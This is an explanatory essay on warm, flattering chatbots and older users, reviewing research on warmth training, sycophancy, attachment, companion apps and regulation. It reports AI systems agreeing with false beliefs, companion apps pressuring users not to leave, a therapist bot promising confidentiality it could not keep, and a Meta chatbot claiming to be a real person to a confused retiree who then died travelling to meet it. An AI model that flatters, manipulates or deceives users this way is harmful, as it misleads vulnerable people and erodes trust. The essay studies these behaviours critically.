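In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models on the warmer replies and compared them with the original models on questions with clear right answers.

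The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on trivia.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The second result is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A warm model is therefore most likely to fail users such as a lonely person who is wrong about her medicine.

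The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. In Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint, instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

The models all date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. A company could also train a model to be both warm and accurate. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

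Warmth in conversational AI can cause overtrust in a different way from the one people feared with robots, because it can change both how accurate a system is and how much people rely on it. Suppose Mr Hara asks a chatbot 100 health questions. The plain version gets 20 wrong, and he follows 70 percent of its answers, whether right or wrong. The warm version gets 27 wrong, and because he likes it, he follows 80 percent. With the warm version, he acts on about 22 wrong answers instead of 14, but only about two more right ones.

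Ibrahim and colleagues tested only models, so they can't tell us whether Mr Hara would rely more on the warm version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about that in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 leading models and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be wrong.

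In one experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or more willing to disagree. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

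In another of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately, and a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how people judged the quarrel. This is good evidence that charming language is fairly harmless by itself. In practice, warmth and agreement may be hard to separate, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm also became more likely to agree with false beliefs.

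An older person's quarrel could be with one of the few people who still visit. If a chatbot assures a widow that her daughter was unreasonable, the widow may not call to make up. The nursing home resident in Osaka who felt that RoBoHoN was cheering her on against other residents may have had a similar experience, although RoBoHoN only followed scripts.

### Do people become attached to warm chatbots?

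Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this question. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then strengthened or weakened it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults they had surveyed to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

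The friendly versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. People didn't find them more helpful than the cold versions. Users of the friendly versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

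After a month of conversations, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Some people who said goodbye were probably just being polite, but politeness doesn't easily explain the difference between the groups. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

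Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 percent of people showed signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to leave it. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because random drift would put about a quarter of people in this group if the classification depended only on whether each rating rose or fell. The comparison between versions is more convincing. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

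Using a friendly version of the conversational AI for a month had no measurable effect on people's loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, apparently because the political conversations helped.

Attachment peaked at a setting halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from normal to that peak.

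*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a four-week study of ChatGPT by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people, with an average age of about 40, to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

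People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their earlier scores. But people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so someone who was becoming lonelier for another reason may have talked to the chatbot more. The result therefore doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

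People who used ChatGPT's engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text for the same amount of time. This is evidence against the view that more charm means more dependency. However, people talked to the engaging voice for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any dependency that the voice caused by keeping them talking longer.

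### What happens when someone says goodbye?

A resident who has had enough of Paro can hand it back, but some companion apps make leaving harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having a language model play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

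On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did this, so a companion can be friendly without pressuring users to stay.

The researchers then tried similar replies on 1,161 American adults, who had just spent 15 minutes talking to a companion called Jessie. The table shows how long people stayed after saying goodbye.

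| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A protest that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

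The hint kept people writing by making them curious, and all the manipulative replies made some people angry enough to answer. Enjoyment wasn't the reason people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent answered politely.

These people stayed only an extra minute and a half, and guilt didn't explain why they stayed. But they had known Jessie for just 15 minutes. Guilt could be much stronger after six months, especially for someone who believes the companion has feelings. People like the residents who worried about what a robot cat wanted would find a plea not to leave especially hard to ignore.

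The tactics may also be bad for business. In another experiment, they made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

### What if the company changes the chatbot or sells it?

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI later announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o in February 2026.

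Many of the protesters described the change as losing a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

Most of the women in Osaka who got a replacement RoBoHoN didn't notice, since its looks and character were much the same. ChatGPT's character changed while the screen stayed the same, so an update could feel like a loss even though the user still had the app.

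These comments don't show how common such distress was, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. Some users also simply thought the new model performed worse.

Selling users' records raises a different problem. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the company's records cover about 21 million users and include intimate conversations, and that 42 state attorneys general opposed their sale.

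A buyer has bid more than $32 million for Character.ai, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Chat histories will move to the new owner, except those of users under 18. The company says it is not selling the data to a data buyer and that the transfer lets people keep their characters. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

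A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a court filing by state attorneys general for this account. The chatbot could not keep that promise, which encouraged the same kind of relational trust that the Osaka woman placed in RoBoHoN when she said the robot wouldn't repeat what she told it.

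Protecting users' secrets can conflict with protecting their attachment. If Character.AI deleted every conversation, strangers couldn't read them, but people would lose companions they may have talked to for years. The simplest solution would be to ask each user before the transfer.

### The man who went to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and was having bouts of confusion. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who had been writing to him on Facebook Messenger, but the "woman" was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Meta. Horwitz (2025) reports the case in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript.

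His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his wife hid his phone. They didn't know the friend was a chatbot. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

The conversation began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the chatbot's name, next to a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. He repeatedly asked the chatbot, Billie, whether it was real. It said it was and gave him an address and a door code.

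His questions suggest that he didn't trust the chatbot blindly. He suspected something was wrong and tried to check, but the chatbot gave him a false answer. His daughter thinks he probably wouldn't have believed in the woman if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. Meta declined to comment on his death. Its internal standards at the time didn't restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people.

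One death can't show how often such things happen, and his fall was an accident that could have happened on any journey. But the case combines risks that mostly appeared separately in the robot studies. He had a failing memory, believed the chatbot was a person, and acted on its suggestions with nobody checking the conversation.

### Five predictions

The robot studies suggest five predictions about older people and charming chatbots, and experiments could refute all of them.

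**Telling people that a chatbot is a machine will not settle what they believe about it.** People respond automatically to lifelike behaviour even when they know the facts, as did the patient who loved Paro and remarked on its batteries. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had agreed to talk to an AI, yet after a month, those with friendly versions rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed and were about 5 points more inclined to believe that it really is conscious. Most people still thought it isn't conscious, so disclosure is worthwhile.

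Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect them from flattery either. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the reply influenced both groups about equally. To test the prediction, researchers could give older users either a warm chatbot or a plain one and remind them in every conversation that they are talking to a program. The prediction would be wrong if, after several months, users of the warm chatbot were no more likely than users of the plain one to think that it cared about them.

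**Liking will fade faster than the wish to keep using the chatbot.** Talking to it can become a habit that outlasts the novelty. The women who got RoBoHoN back mostly wanted to keep it, although their moods showed no lasting improvement. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern, but their study lasted only four weeks. The prediction would be wrong if, in a six-month trial, people got bored and stopped using the chatbot, as they did with ifbot, or still liked it as much as they did in the first week.

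**Withdrawing a chatbot, or changing its character, will seriously hurt a minority of users.** Those with few other people to talk to will probably suffer most, because they have less to replace it with. Some people were very upset to lose GPT-4o, but their reaction doesn't show how many felt that way or for how long. To test the prediction, researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they start using a chatbot, while they use it, and for two months after it is withdrawn, and compare them with people who keep theirs. The prediction would be wrong if either hardly anyone or most people ended up worse off than before they started.

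**Charm will do the most damage when people can't see the mistake.** People can lose trust only over mistakes they notice, as older adults did with the friendly robot's medication error. Flattery is hard to notice because it feels like good advice, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated it as better advice. Kirk and colleagues' results are evidence against this prediction, because their friendly versions seemed no more helpful than the cold ones and raised people's reliance on the chatbot by less than 3 points.

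A direct test would have a warm chatbot and a plain one make the same mistakes, some obvious and some subtle, and measure how often people follow them. The prediction fails if people follow the subtle mistakes equally often from both chatbots.

**The people around the user will matter more than the chatbot's personality.** In Japan's national trial, organisations that used the same robot had very different results, mainly because of what staff did with it. Almost nobody has tested this with chatbots. Wongbandue's family was attentive but learned about Billie only after his fall, so relatives may need to know about the chatbot as well as be nearby. To test the prediction, researchers could randomly assign older users a warm or plain chatbot, with or without a weekly check-in call from a person. The prediction would be wrong if the calls changed dependency and mistaken beliefs less than the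 chatbot's personality did.

### Which safeguards would help?

The simplest safeguard is for a chatbot to answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether it is real. According to Horwitz, New York requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and Maine also has a disclosure law. But Wongbandue's chat already started with a notice, and the whole transcript is only about a thousand words long, so a reminder every three hours might never have appeared. An honest answer to his question would have reached him when he had doubts and was looking for information.

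Users should also be able to leave easily. 智通財經's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025) reports that China's draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, said services must not prevent users from leaving and must stop promptly when someone asks to exit. Flourish's polite goodbyes suggest this is easy to achieve.

Companies should test a chatbot's accuracy again after they make it warmer. The tests should include users who are sad and mistaken, because the extra errors were most common with these users. A care home that wants a gentle manner could start by asking an accurate model to be kind, instead of buying one retrained for warmth, but it would still need to check the answers.

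Before withdrawing a popular model, a company could give users several months' notice and let the most attached keep it longer. Yamazaki and colleagues suggest something similar for robots. Keeping a model available should be easier with software, since an old model doesn't wear out and need spare parts as AIBO did, but the company would have to pay to keep running it.

Someone also needs to act as the facilitator. A relative or care worker could help set up the chatbot, ask about it now and then, and learn the names of any new friends. That person needn't read the conversations, because doing so would expose confidences the user never agreed to share with them.

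China has started to regulate AI companions. Its final rules, issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July and make providers liable if they don't comply, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. China Daily reports that the rules apply to services in China that imitate a human personality and offer continuous emotional interaction, and that an official named companionship for the elderly as a growing use. The rules include provisions for elderly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Providers must also assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

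American state laws are narrower. Just Security describes them as fragmented and centred on protecting children and preventing suicide, and argues that the country should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compared China's draft with laws in New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). Xin argues that the American approach lets adults decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable.

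A competent 80-year-old shouldn't need permission to enjoy a flirtatious chatbot, and a rule that treated everyone over a certain age as vulnerable would be insulting. But leaving the decision to the user works badly for someone who can't tell that she is talking to a program. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring honest answers and an easy way to end the conversation, would remove the need to decide who is vulnerable.

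Much also depends on which products the rules cover. China's draft could apply only to AI companions or to nearly all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' survey who turned to AI for company used general-purpose chatbots, so a law limited to companion apps would miss them.
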